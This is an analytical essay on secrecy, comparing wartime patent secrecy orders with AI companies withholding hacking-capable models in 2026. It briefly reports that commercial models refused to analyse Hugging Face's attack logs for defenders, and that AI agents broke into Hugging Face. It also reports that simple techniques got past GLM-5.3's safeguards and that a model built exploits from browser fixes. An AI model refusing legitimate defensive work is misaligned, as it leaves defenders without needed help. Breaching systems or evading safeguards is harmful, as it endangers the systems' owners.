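It was also an easy case. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) described the findings as theoretical and no threat to current systems. An attacker would need a kind of quantum computer that doesn't exist yet. Publication therefore gave cryptographers time to study the weakness while governments and companies were still adopting lattice systems. Some cybersecurity experts still thought the announcement was too alarming.

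### The discoveries that remain unpublished

Two days later, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices disclosed that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use," but said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat." Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also urged a faster switch to quantum-resistant encryption.

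At first it was unclear whether the officials meant Anthropic's lattice results. Britain's cybersecurity agency then said the unpublished discoveries were separate from those results, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Much less is public about these discoveries than about Anthropic's results.

| | Lattice results | Unpublished discoveries |
|---|---|---|
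| Who found them | An internal Claude model at Anthropic | More than one AI company; no names made public |
| Who learned of them first | The US government and the review panel | The US government; Britain's agency has confirmed that they exist |
| Who decided whether to publish | Anthropic | No public answer |
| What would allow publication | Already public | No public answer |

The last two rows matter most. If the companies chose to stay silent, any of them could change its mind at any time. If officials required the silence, there should be a legal basis for it and a way to challenge it. The NSA credits the companies with working with the government to "responsibly disclose" the discoveries. That sounds voluntary, like the custom among security researchers of reporting a software flaw to those who can fix it before telling the public.

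The NSA did advise the operators of military and classified networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, and to find and remove several methods that it doesn't approve for those networks. Some of these methods are widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. The NSA didn't say in its guidance that anyone had broken or weakened them. For systems that can't change yet, it suggested stronger versions of established methods as a stopgap.

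*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, although many readers assumed it had. The experts still wanted businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

### Reviewers, deadlines and warnings

The case for delaying publication is stronger now than it was in 1978. Davida and Nicolai invented new ways to protect information, so secrecy kept a useful product from the public. The discoveries of 2026 concern weaknesses in systems people already rely on, and publishing the details might help attackers until users replace those systems.

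Still, someone has to judge each case, and the NSA shouldn't do it alone. It has the expertise, but it also reads foreign communications. A weakness is valuable to the agency for as long as its targets don't know about it, so the agency may have a reason to want it kept secret longer. The Study Group was right to want a majority of outsiders on the review committee it proposed. Those outsiders would need clearances and access to the evidence, which the group's own members never had.

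A panel like the one that assessed the lattice results could do this work. If a finding must stay secret for now, the panel's members could at least sign a statement saying they had examined the evidence and agreed with the official warning. That would have spared people some of the guesswork in December.

Reviewers also need a deadline, and the NSF's condition on Adleman's grant is a reasonable template. He had to hold back potentially sensitive results while officials reviewed them, but for no more than 60 days. Under a similar rule, the discoverer could publish after 60 days unless the panel justified an extension in writing, as De Mooy proposes for model reviews.

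The panel can't wait until everyone is safe. An executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish the rest. More than one AI company is already making such discoveries, so a secret is unlikely to last that long. A delay also can't protect everything, because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. People who send sensitive messages need an early warning, even if they never learn the details.

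A useful warning would identify the systems to replace and the date to replace them by, without explaining the weakness. The NSA's list of methods to remove comes close, since an engineer can follow it without knowing what prompted it. A short list could also show attackers where to look, but officials can reduce that risk by including other outdated methods that people should replace anyway.

Stopping publication can also reveal information. In April 1940, American physicists agreed among themselves to stop publishing work that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. Two years later, the Soviet physicist G. N. Flyorov noticed that the leading researchers in the field no longer appeared in the journals. He concluded that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build its own bomb.

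Voluntary review may be easier to run with a handful of AI companies than it was with professors, since delaying a paper harms a company much less than it harms a young academic. But a company that published against the NSA's advice might risk a letter like the one that shut off Fable 5.

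## Leaks and independent rediscovery

A government or company can lose exclusive control of a secret when a spy, thief or careless employee leaks it, or when someone else discovers the same thing independently. Clearances and locked vaults help prevent leaks but do little about rediscovery. A secrecy order has the same limit, because it binds the inventor who receives it but not a foreign engineer who has the same idea.

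### A simple model

Suppose a secret leaks at a rate of *a* per year and other people rediscover it at a rate of *b* per year. The chance that it is still exclusive after *t* years is

exp(−(a + b)t)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The two rates add up because either event is enough to end exclusivity. If *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.10, the chance of lasting five years is exp(−0.75), or about 47%. The median lifetime is 0.693 divided by (a + b), which is 4.6 years here, and a leak will end the secret in one case out of three.

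The formula assumes that both rates stay constant, so a ten-year-old secret is as likely to survive the next year as a new one. That is implausible if rivals get closer to the idea every month. The formula also assumes that leaks and rediscoveries are independent. But a rumour of success can point a rival's researchers in the right direction, and an employee who changes jobs may bring part of an idea that new colleagues complete.

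### The atomic bomb

More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, and most of them didn't know what they were making. This secrecy didn't stop Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, because his job required him to understand the design. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, had also passed on information about it. Neither man knew about the other, so Soviet officials could check their accounts against each other.

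The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb in August 1949. The CIA had thought 1953 was the most likely date. Historians often estimate that spying saved Soviet scientists only a year or two, because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. Soviet physicists could also design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested one that was lighter and more powerful than the copy. Perfect security at Los Alamos would have delayed the Soviet bomb a little, but independent rediscovery would probably still have ended the American monopoly in the early 1950s.

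### Public-key cryptography

Some organisations do keep their secrets. Gross's research suggests that wartime secrecy orders mostly kept inventions out of public view. Britain's codebreaking agency, GCHQ, hid one of the most important ideas in modern cryptography for 28 years.

In 1969 James Ellis of GCHQ realised that two people could, in principle, exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, but he had no practical way to do it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, heard about the problem and reportedly found a method in about half an hour. Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

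Two years later, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in the United States, along with a method like Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. Ellis's idea had stayed exclusive for about seven years, Cocks's method for less than four, and Williamson's for about two.

Nothing suggests that a leak helped the Americans. GCHQ acknowledged the work only in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. For the last two decades of secrecy, it was protecting little more than the fact that it had made the discovery first.

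### Secret software flaws

Software flaws are better evidence of rediscovery rates because there are thousands of them, and people who find one often keep it secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined about 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws, from a private collection. It estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws per year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that 15 to 20% of the flaws in its much larger sample were rediscovered within a year.

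A flaw with a 5.7% annual chance of rediscovery has a median lifetime of about 12 years. At 15% the median is just over four years, and at 20% it is just over three.

Much of the difference probably comes from which flaws the researchers could see. The owners of RAND's collection wanted exploits that would last, so they had reason to avoid flaws that others could easily find. Herr and colleagues used reported flaws in popular software such as web browsers, where many people look for flaws and companies pay rewards for reporting them. RAND also couldn't count a rediscovery if the second finder kept it secret, as a foreign spy agency would.

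Independent rediscovery may have no single correct rate. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that people rediscover severe flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers more often than minor ones, and severe flaws also earn larger rewards.

The rediscovery rate may not be constant either. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (2018) used edits to more than a billion lines of open-source code as a rough measure of the chance that someone would notice a flaw. Programmers made many edits in the first few versions after a release and then settled into a steady pace, so a constant rate fits old code better than new. RAND's exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, whereas a constant rate of 5.7% a year would imply 17 years, so either the rate varied or something besides rediscovery was ending the exploits' usefulness.

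Both 2017 estimates predate AI systems that can search for flaws by themselves, and are almost certainly too low now. The partners in Project Glasswing alone found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months. Nobody seems to have measured a new rate. If AI has multiplied RAND's rate by ten, the median lifetime has fallen from 12 years to about 14 months. Discoveries are also less independent than they were, because two teams running the same model on the same browser will tend to find the same flaws.

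AI also makes it easier to find a flaw by studying its fix, so defenders can reveal a flaw by repairing it. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's public code before the updates reach users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model turned these fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

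### How long a withheld AI capability lasts

For a withheld AI model, the closest thing to a rediscovery rate is the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares the date an open-weight model's weights came out with the release date of the first publicly available closed model with the same score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Several other leading open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at release.

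Other measurements of general ability give longer lags. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, reported an average lag of four months since January. On May 1, CAISI (2026) put one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. The estimates used different tests, and an average over several models can differ from the result for one.

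Hacking ability matters more here, since it is the main reason companies have given for restricting access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. According to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that the new figure was not a prediction of how soon open models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

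On August 14 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and delayed the release of its weights for two weeks while it tested safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time.

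Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but independent figures suggest a similar lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) estimate that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. They published in October, roughly that long after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

The lifetime of Mythos Preview's hacking ability as a secret depends on whom Anthropic wanted to exclude.

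| Who had a roughly comparable capability | When | Time since Anthropic's staff began using theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first outside partners | April 7 | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI, with GPT-5.5 | April | 9 weeks at most |
| The public, behind filters, with Fable 5 | June 9 | 15 weeks |
| Anyone with enough computers, with GLM-5.3 | About August 28 | 26 weeks |

Rival companies' models were again close in ability in the autumn. Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the model only tied Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released about a month before, on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The tie suggests that a leading company should expect to have a new capability to itself for only a month or two. It doesn't make Google's decision pointless, because the index doesn't measure how well a model's filters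 work or how good it is at any one dangerous task.

A fair estimate is that open-weight models catch up in four to seven months. If the median is six months, the combined rate in the formula is about 1.4 per year, and a capability has a 25% chance of staying exclusive for a year. At RAND's old rate, a software flaw had a 94% chance of staying exclusive that long.

The exponential formula fits AI models less well than it fits flaws, though. A rival needs months to train a model, so the risk is low in the first few weeks and then rises steeply. The lag also varies by skill. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models at hacking, although by Raschka's measure it was only 95 days behind overall.

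### Copying through outputs and theft of weights

Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a rival's model, falls between leakage and rediscovery. The weights never leave the first company's machines, but the second company learns from the finished model.

Many Americans suspect that Chinese developers have caught up this way. According to a summary of Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers suggested that Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The White House argued in an April memo that such copies seem comparable on selected tests but lack the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of an earlier GLM model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers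 the simpler explanation that Z.ai is very good at building models.

Withholding a model prevents distillation but doesn't stop a skilled competitor from developing the same capability independently. GLM-5.3 is an ambiguous case. Z.ai can't have had much chance to query Mythos Preview, which was open only to selected organisations. But Fable 5, from the same class, first went on sale about nine weeks before Z.ai's announcement, and its filters against copying may not have worked. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so at least some of its skill probably didn't come from distillation.

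Fear of being copied also gives companies a commercial reason to withhold their best models. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that companies would sell only cheaper models distilled from their best one, so rivals could copy only the distilled versions.

The most direct form of leakage is theft of a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on an internet forum. Anthropic's partners can't leak Mythos Preview this way, because they send requests to the model and never hold its weights. The remaining threats are hackers and insiders, and an insider like Fuchs would be hard to spot for the same reason he was. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney add that internal models help to build their successors, so one security failure could affect several generations.

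Nobody can estimate the theft rate well, because a spy agency that had stolen a model would keep quiet about it. If the risk of theft is 10% a year and the rediscovery rate is 1.4 a year, theft lowers the chance that a capability stays exclusive for six months only from 50% to about 47%. Rediscovery by rivals therefore affects open availability much more than theft does.

Someone who stole Mythos Preview's weights in early March would have been about six months ahead of anyone who waited for a rival model, GLM-5.3. The thief would have needed only computers to use the weights, whereas Soviet physicists spent four years turning a stolen design into a bomb.

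### Whether an announcement helps rivals

Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do on the same day it refused to release the model. An announcement like this shows that the capability is possible, which can be the most valuable part of a secret. Stalin learned from the destruction of Hiroshima that an atomic bomb worked, and within two weeks he had put a new committee in charge of a much larger Soviet effort.

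However, knowing that something is possible doesn't always help. GCHQ's mathematicians knew from Ellis that public-key cryptography was possible, but they still took more than three years to find a method. They needed someone with Cocks's background in number theory.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 too soon after Mythos Preview to have built it in response. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months after Mythos Preview, which was long enough to change some of its training, so news of Anthropic's model may have encouraged Z.ai to concentrate on hacking. But Anthropic had attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill mostly to general skill with software, which every developer was already trying to improve.

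Keeping quiet about a capability might not have helped much anyway. Participants in the study by Field and colleagues mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities and insiders who leak milestones. Silence can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in Western journals, and inferred that the research had become secret.

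An announcement probably speeds up rivals most when it reveals a surprising goal or a method. Announcing that a model could find flaws in browsers gave competent competitors little information they couldn't have guessed, and it warned everyone who runs a browser. Describing the training that produced the skill would help competitors more. Anthropic seems to make a similar distinction, since it let METR publish its conclusion about faster progress but redacted much of the evidence.

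### Who a delay really delays

The simple formula treats everyone outside the company as one group. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) separates them into sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and the many defenders who aren't on any partner list. A delay has value only if it holds back the attackers more than the defenders.

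In his model, each sophisticated adversary and each excluded defender gets an adequate substitute for the withheld model after a random time. The chance that they are still waiting falls exponentially, as in the formula above, at a rate that is the sum of the rates for all their routes, including theft, distillation and rivals' releases. He assumes that these rates are constant, that one group's success doesn't affect the other's, and that a substitute is either good enough or useless. He then compares four policies by their benefits minus their harms, giving less weight to the distant future and subtracting a one-time penalty for irreversible losses.

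Commey's illustrative rates for obtaining a withheld model are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 12.6 and 17 months. His first proposition is that withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when the adversaries' rate is higher, as it is here. If nobody can download the model, the group that is better at getting it some other way will have it for longer.

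His second proposition is that someone with a rate of λ still lacks a substitute after *t* years with probability exp(−λt), which is also the share of the capability's usefulness that an immediate release would add at that date. After one year, this share is 39% for the adversaries, 50% for the defenders and close to 100% for opportunists, who have almost no other route. So withholding delays unsophisticated attackers most, excluded defenders next and spy agencies least.

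That ranking doesn't establish that companies should release their models. Opportunists could do a great deal of damage, and a capability may be several times more useful for attack than for defence. Commey's third proposition, in a simplified version of the model, is that if the speed of sophisticated adversaries can change which policy is better, there is a single speed above which open release does more good than control. If misuse by opportunists is bad enough, control is better however fast those adversaries are. The fourth proposition is that the threshold falls when a wide range of defenders can do useful work that a few selected partners can't.

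The fifth proposition applies to programmes like Project Glasswing, which give selected defenders a head start. If defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of λ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that the defenders finish first and in time is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey sets the defenders' rate (μ) at 2.5 a year, which means they take about five months on average. If the adversaries' rate (λ) is 1.4, as the open-weight lag suggests, a head start has at best a 64% chance of succeeding, even with no planned end. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4), a year's head start succeeds only 11% of the time. The calculation counts users as protected only once they have installed a fix, which is why the exploits built from Firefox's own fixes are such a bad sign.

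Commey also ran the model with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders followed by release in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3%, and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages aren't probabilities. Commey chose the inputs for illustration because nobody has measured most of them, and the share for continued control moved between 7.7% and 32.3% when he narrowed or widened their ranges.

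Independence is probably the assumption that fits 2026 worst, and Commey acknowledges this limit. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, attackers and defenders got a substitute on the same day. After that, they differed in their ability to use it. Moonshot recommends running its Kimi K3 model on at least 64 specialised processors, which a criminal group might rent more readily than a small hospital could.

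Before an open release, defenders who aren't on a partner list can be worse off than the model suggests. ORF Middle East, a think tank, points out that such lists can't anticipate who will be attacked next. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents. Commey recounts that commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. One incident can't show how often models refuse such requests from defenders, and Commey says this still needs measuring.

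## What secrecy cost inventors and later innovation

Commey's inputs were mostly illustrative, but economists have measured some of the effects of keeping inventions secret. During the Second World War the Patent Office imposed more than 11,000 secrecy orders and then lifted nearly all of them at once, so researchers can trace what happened to the inventions and their owners.

### Measuring the effect of wartime secrecy

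Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the records of three wartime agencies to identify 8,475 secret applications, about three-quarters of the total. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. The Patent Office kept about one in 25 wartime applications secret, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015.

Officials picked out important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would misleadingly suggest that secrecy was good for an invention. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations from later patents as typical patents of the same type and year.

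Gross therefore compared long secrecy with short secrecy. Nearly all the orders ended in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from early 1945 for a few months. For each filing year, he measured the gap between secret and open patents in the same technical class, then checked whether it was wider for inventions kept secret longest. He left out the atomic bomb patents, which stayed secret long after the war.

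The files also let him test whether military importance, rather than secrecy, explained his results. Officials had considered secrecy for about 19,000 other applications but left them open. Those inventions had also looked militarily important, so they should show the same pattern if importance was the cause.

### Fewer inventions built on the secret ones

Patent examiners added most citations in this period, and they cited an older patent when it was close enough to matter in judging a new one. A citation therefore shows that a later inventor did closely related work, but not that the inventor had read the earlier patent.

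Across all patents, Gross found no effect of longer secrecy on later citations. He did find an effect for patent owners without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the main wartime research agency. Relative to open patents, their secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited at least once than their secret patents from 1940. That is a large difference, given that 86% of all these patents were cited at least once. Applications that officials had examined but left open showed no such pattern.

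Contractors probably escaped the effect because they could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, who were the most likely to build on them.

Gross found that the drop in citations was concentrated three to four years after filing and then faded, so the ideas were not permanently lost to later inventors. He calls the result a missing generation of follow-on inventions. As expected, citations from an owner's own later patents did not fall, because a secrecy order never stopped a company from learning about its own invention.

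Patents listed citations only from February 1947, which makes citation counts an imperfect measure, so Gross also tracked technical words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Among patents whose owners had no contracts, words from secret patents filed in 1940 appeared in fewer later titles, but words from those filed in 1943 and 1944 did not. This supports the citation result, though fewer than 100 of the 1,143 new words came from secret patents.

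### Companies that left the field

A company that receives a secrecy order has to decide whether to keep inventing in the same field. For each field, Gross compared owners' patenting before and after the war according to how many of their wartime applications had become secret. The table shows how much an owner's chance of patenting anything in a field fell if all of its wartime applications there had become secret, rather than almost none.

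| Drop in percentage points | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | 27 | 30 | 25 |
| Owners without a wartime research contract | 40 | 38 | 26 |
| Owners with fewer than 20 pre-war patents | 67 | 65 | 40 |

These are extreme cases, and an owner with half of its applications kept secret would have had about half the drop. But the effect was still present 15 years after the war. Large companies and contractors showed no clear effect. Owners that had specialised in one field before the war were also much less likely to patent anything afterwards.

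The companies may have stopped inventing in these fields, or kept inventing and avoided the Patent Office. Gross thinks less research is more likely, because he would expect large companies to be the ones switching to trade secrets, and they barely changed. Either outcome hurt the government. Officials discussing a peacetime programme in August 1945 worried that it would lead inventors to hide their work from the government's own screeners.

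Some companies also risked losing rights abroad. National Cash Register stood to lose patent rights in Britain unless it pursued an application, which its American secrecy order forbade.

To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from patent titles. In the 1944 catalogue he found 50 of the 527 terms from open patents and none of the 45 from secret ones. In the 1946 catalogue he found 59 of the open terms and one of the secret terms. By 1955 terms from both groups appeared at similar rates.

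This evidence is weaker than the citation evidence. If the secret terms appeared at the same rate as terms from open patents, we would expect only four or five of them in either catalogue. Chance alone would rarely reduce that number to zero, but Du Pont might have sold some of the chemicals under other names. The missing terms also came mainly from other companies' patents, so Du Pont may have stopped licensing outside inventions rather than held back its own.

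### Whether the secrets held

Gross's wartime evidence suggests that the orders kept inventions out of public view, as officials wanted. He searched Google's collection of scanned books for new technical words from the patents, such as "radar" and "penicillin". Before 1945, words from secret patents were about as common as words from open ones. After 1945, their use jumped, rising by about 0.4 more uses per million words of print than that of words from open patents. This was a large increase for a group of words that averaged only 0.2 uses per million.

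The end of the war can't easily explain the whole difference. People might have written more about radar after the war even without secrecy orders, but there was no comparable jump in the use of words from applications that officials had examined and left open.

The test covers only print, and nothing that Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union would have appeared in Google's books. Ordinary military classification was also in force, so the secrecy orders can't be credited with the whole effect. Gross shows only that the public stayed ignorant, which is easier to achieve than keeping a foreign government ignorant.

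### How far to trust the results

Reviewers seem to have become less selective during the war, since they imposed secrecy on about 25% of the applications they examined in 1941 and 40% in 1945. If they had become more selective, the secret patents of 1945 would have been better inventions than those of 1940 and would have attracted more citations for that reason. The length of secret patents, which predicts later citations, also stayed steady relative to that of open patents.

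The quarter of secret applications that Gross could not identify is a smaller problem. Some of them must be in his comparison group, which would make the effect of secrecy look weaker than it was.

The results for companies have a different weakness, since a maker of military equipment might have left its field in 1946 because the army stopped buying rather than because of secrecy. But the technical classes with the most secrecy orders dipped only briefly after the war and then kept growing quickly, so a general collapse in demand doesn't explain the results well. That growth also suggests that secrecy did limited damage to invention as a whole, though Gross had no clean comparison for the whole economy.

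*The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), the first version of the study, which later changed, reported that newcomers' share of patents in the most affected classes fell by nearly 10% after the war and took almost a decade to recover. It also included a case study of synthetic rubber companies that agreed in December 1941 to share patents and technical information. By the later years of the war, their new patents increasingly resembled each other's secret ones, suggesting that sharing may have undone some of the harm.

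Neither finding is in the 2022 version, which adds the analysis of companies' patenting that the first version left to future research. The two findings may still be right, but it is safer not to rely on them. The findings on follow-on invention, Du Pont's catalogues and concealment appear in both versions.

### Secrecy orders in peacetime

De Rassenfosse and colleagues used the 2,542 formerly secret patents they had identified to ask a similar question about the 1951 Act, but they wanted to compare secrecy with disclosure rather than long secrecy with short. Because nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, they studied the older, open patents that the secret ones had built on.

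Suppose a secret radar patent from 1988 cites an open antenna patent from 1980. If secrecy delays work in that area, the antenna patent should attract fewer new citations while the order lasts. The researchers matched each older patent cited by a secret one with others cited by ordinary patents instead. The matches came from the same technical class and year and had exactly the same number of citations up to the date of the order. The main comparison used orders lasting at least three years, which left 505 older patents cited by secret ones and 1,244 matches.

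While the orders lasted, the patents behind secret inventions received about 1.35 fewer citations each than patents in the matched group, a reduction of roughly a third. The researchers report 41% because they divided by the average for both groups, 3.31. Dividing by the matched group's average of 3.72 gives about 36%, and a statistical model better suited to counts gives 29%. Five years after publication, the loss had grown to about 2.5 citations, so inventors did not make up the missing work after the inventions became public.

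Orders lasting less than a year had no detectable effect. This supports the method, because the Patent Office didn't publish applications before grant in those years, so such short orders made little difference to when anyone could read the patent. Citations also fell from companies without defence research contracts, which had less reason to avoid patenting for fear of an order. The fall was concentrated among inventors more than 500 kilometres away, perhaps because people nearby learned enough through local contacts to carry on.

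Both studies found that secrecy led to the loss of a round of follow-on inventions. Their effect sizes aren't comparable, because Gross's main figure is the chance of any citation at all, while the later study counts citations. Defence contractors showed no effect in the wartime study but did cite less in the later one. Both studies are limited to inventions that eventually became public.

### Compensation for the inventor

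Inventors bear some of these costs directly, and the law offers a way to recover them. Under the 1940 law, they could sue only if they had obeyed the secrecy order, offered the invention to the government and eventually received a patent. Gross notes that historical records contain only a handful of claims from wartime inventors, few of which succeeded.

Section 183 of the 1951 Act is more generous. An inventor can claim compensation for the damage an order caused, for the government's use of the invention, or for both. The right begins when the Patent Office says that only the secrecy order is preventing a patent, so an inventor whose application fails for another reason gets nothing. The right ends six years after the patent issues.

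The inventor applies for compensation to the agency that asked for the order, which can settle the whole claim. If the two can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest in the Court of Federal Claims or a local federal court. Suppose the agency thinks $1 million is fair and the inventor wants $3 million. The agency can pay up to $750,000 at first. If it pays that much and a judge later awards $2 million in total, the government owes another $1.25 million.

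An inventor who never applied to the agency can still sue in the Court of Federal Claims once the patent issues. In either case, the government can argue in its defense that the patent is invalid. Someone who made the invention while working full-time for the government has no claim.

Inventors can prove that the government used an invention more easily than they can prove that a secrecy order caused them damage. Farrand could point to more than $45 million in gun sights and parts that the government had bought from Kodak, and a court could calculate a royalty from that. A 5% royalty on $45 million, for example, would be $2.25 million. Conductron would have had to show how many engineers would have bought its radar-absorbing tiles if the company had been free to mention them. A private inventor with no product and no customers has an even harder time, because the order prevents the sales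 that would prove the loss.

The claims that reached court also moved slowly. Thirteen years after applying for his patent, Halpern had won only the right to a closed trial. A decade after his secrecy order ended, Clift still couldn't see the documents he needed.

### What withholding an AI model costs

The main costs of secret inventions have counterparts in AI, but the evidence is much thinner.

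| | Secret inventions | Withheld AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-on work not done | Measured in two studies | Not measured |
| Customers cut off | Catalogues of one company | Length of the June 2026 shutdown known; losses unknown |
| Defenders and researchers without the tool | Not measured | Flaws found by partners counted; flaws others could have found unknown |
| Advantage for a few companies | Small owners lost most | Developers report their own productivity; effect on rivals unknown |
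| Harm avoided | Silence in print measured; military benefit unknown | Not measured |

Defenders probably suffer the most urgent harm from withheld AI capabilities. The organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June had gone without Claude Mythos Preview for two months while the first partners used it to repair their software. Partners could help estimate the harm from that wait by recording the age of each flaw they find and whether anyone exploited it during those two months. For example, if a hospital gets access and immediately finds a year-old flaw in its software, it could have fixed that flaw two months earlier.

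Filters place a similar but smaller burden on researchers. Claude Fable 5's filters affect only a small share of sessions, but that figure doesn't show which users are affected. A biologist may run into the filters every day, even though an accountant may never notice them.

The findings on lost follow-on work are harder to apply to AI. A secrecy order hides an idea, whereas a company can withhold a model and still publish its methods or discoveries. Open-weight models also catch up within months, while the main peacetime study looked at orders lasting three years or more. Both differences suggest a smaller loss for AI. However, the fact that short secrecy orders had no effect does not show that short holds on models are harmless. Those orders had no effect because the patents would have stayed unpublished anyway, whereas even a short hold on a model delays customers who could have used it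 from the day of its release.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to voluntary secrecy. A company might have reason to abandon the field, as small patent owners did after the war, if the government blocked it from releasing its model, but not if it chose to withhold the model.

The June 2026 shutdown is the most visible case of customers being cut off. They could still use Anthropic's older models, so their loss was the difference between Fable 5 and the next best tool, plus the trouble of switching. That trouble could be considerable for a company like Legion, which had built its product on Fable 5. When a model has never been on sale, the loss is just as real, but no one can identify who suffered it, as with the chemicals missing from Du Pont's catalogue.

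The last cost in the table may be the largest. Gross suggests that established companies can gain from secrecy because it keeps information from their rivals. An AI developer gains more, since it can also use the withheld model itself. Anthropic's figure for the rise in its staff's code output doesn't separate withheld models from public ones. A developer could report the two separately, which would give regulators some idea of how much of its lead came from tools that nobody else could buy.

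Withholding also prevents harm, but nobody has measured how much for either inventions or AI. Gross did not examine whether wartime secrecy did more good than harm. The question may be easier to answer for AI. If serious cyberattacks rose soon after an open-weight model matched Claude Mythos Preview, withholding Mythos Preview had probably prevented some, and if they didn't, withholding it probably helped less than Anthropic hoped. The comparison would be rough, because defenders had also been fixing software in the meantime.

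It can be reasonable to withhold a model before anyone has measured the harm from withholding it, because a single attack on a power network could outweigh a great deal of lost research. That argument is much stronger for the first few weeks than for an indefinite hold, since a developer that withholds a model for months has time to collect evidence.

### Who should be paid for a blocked model

Nobody reported any compensation for the June shutdown. Section 183 would not have provided any, because it covers only patent applications, and it compensates only the inventor and whoever takes over the inventor's rights. Later inventors who never learned of the idea can't claim, although economists have measured their loss better than any other. A similar law for AI would compensate Anthropic but not Legion.

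Compensating every customer would be unworkable because most would have small losses that are hard to prove. Giving customers notice and time to switch would make more sense when the delay wouldn't be too dangerous.

One reason to pay developers for withheld capabilities is fairness, because one company bears the cost of protecting the public. Another is that the government learns about many dangerous capabilities from the companies that find them. A developer that expects to be blocked without compensation may stop volunteering for review, or test less thoroughly. Small inventors seem to have left their fields, or at least the patent system, after their wartime secrecy orders.

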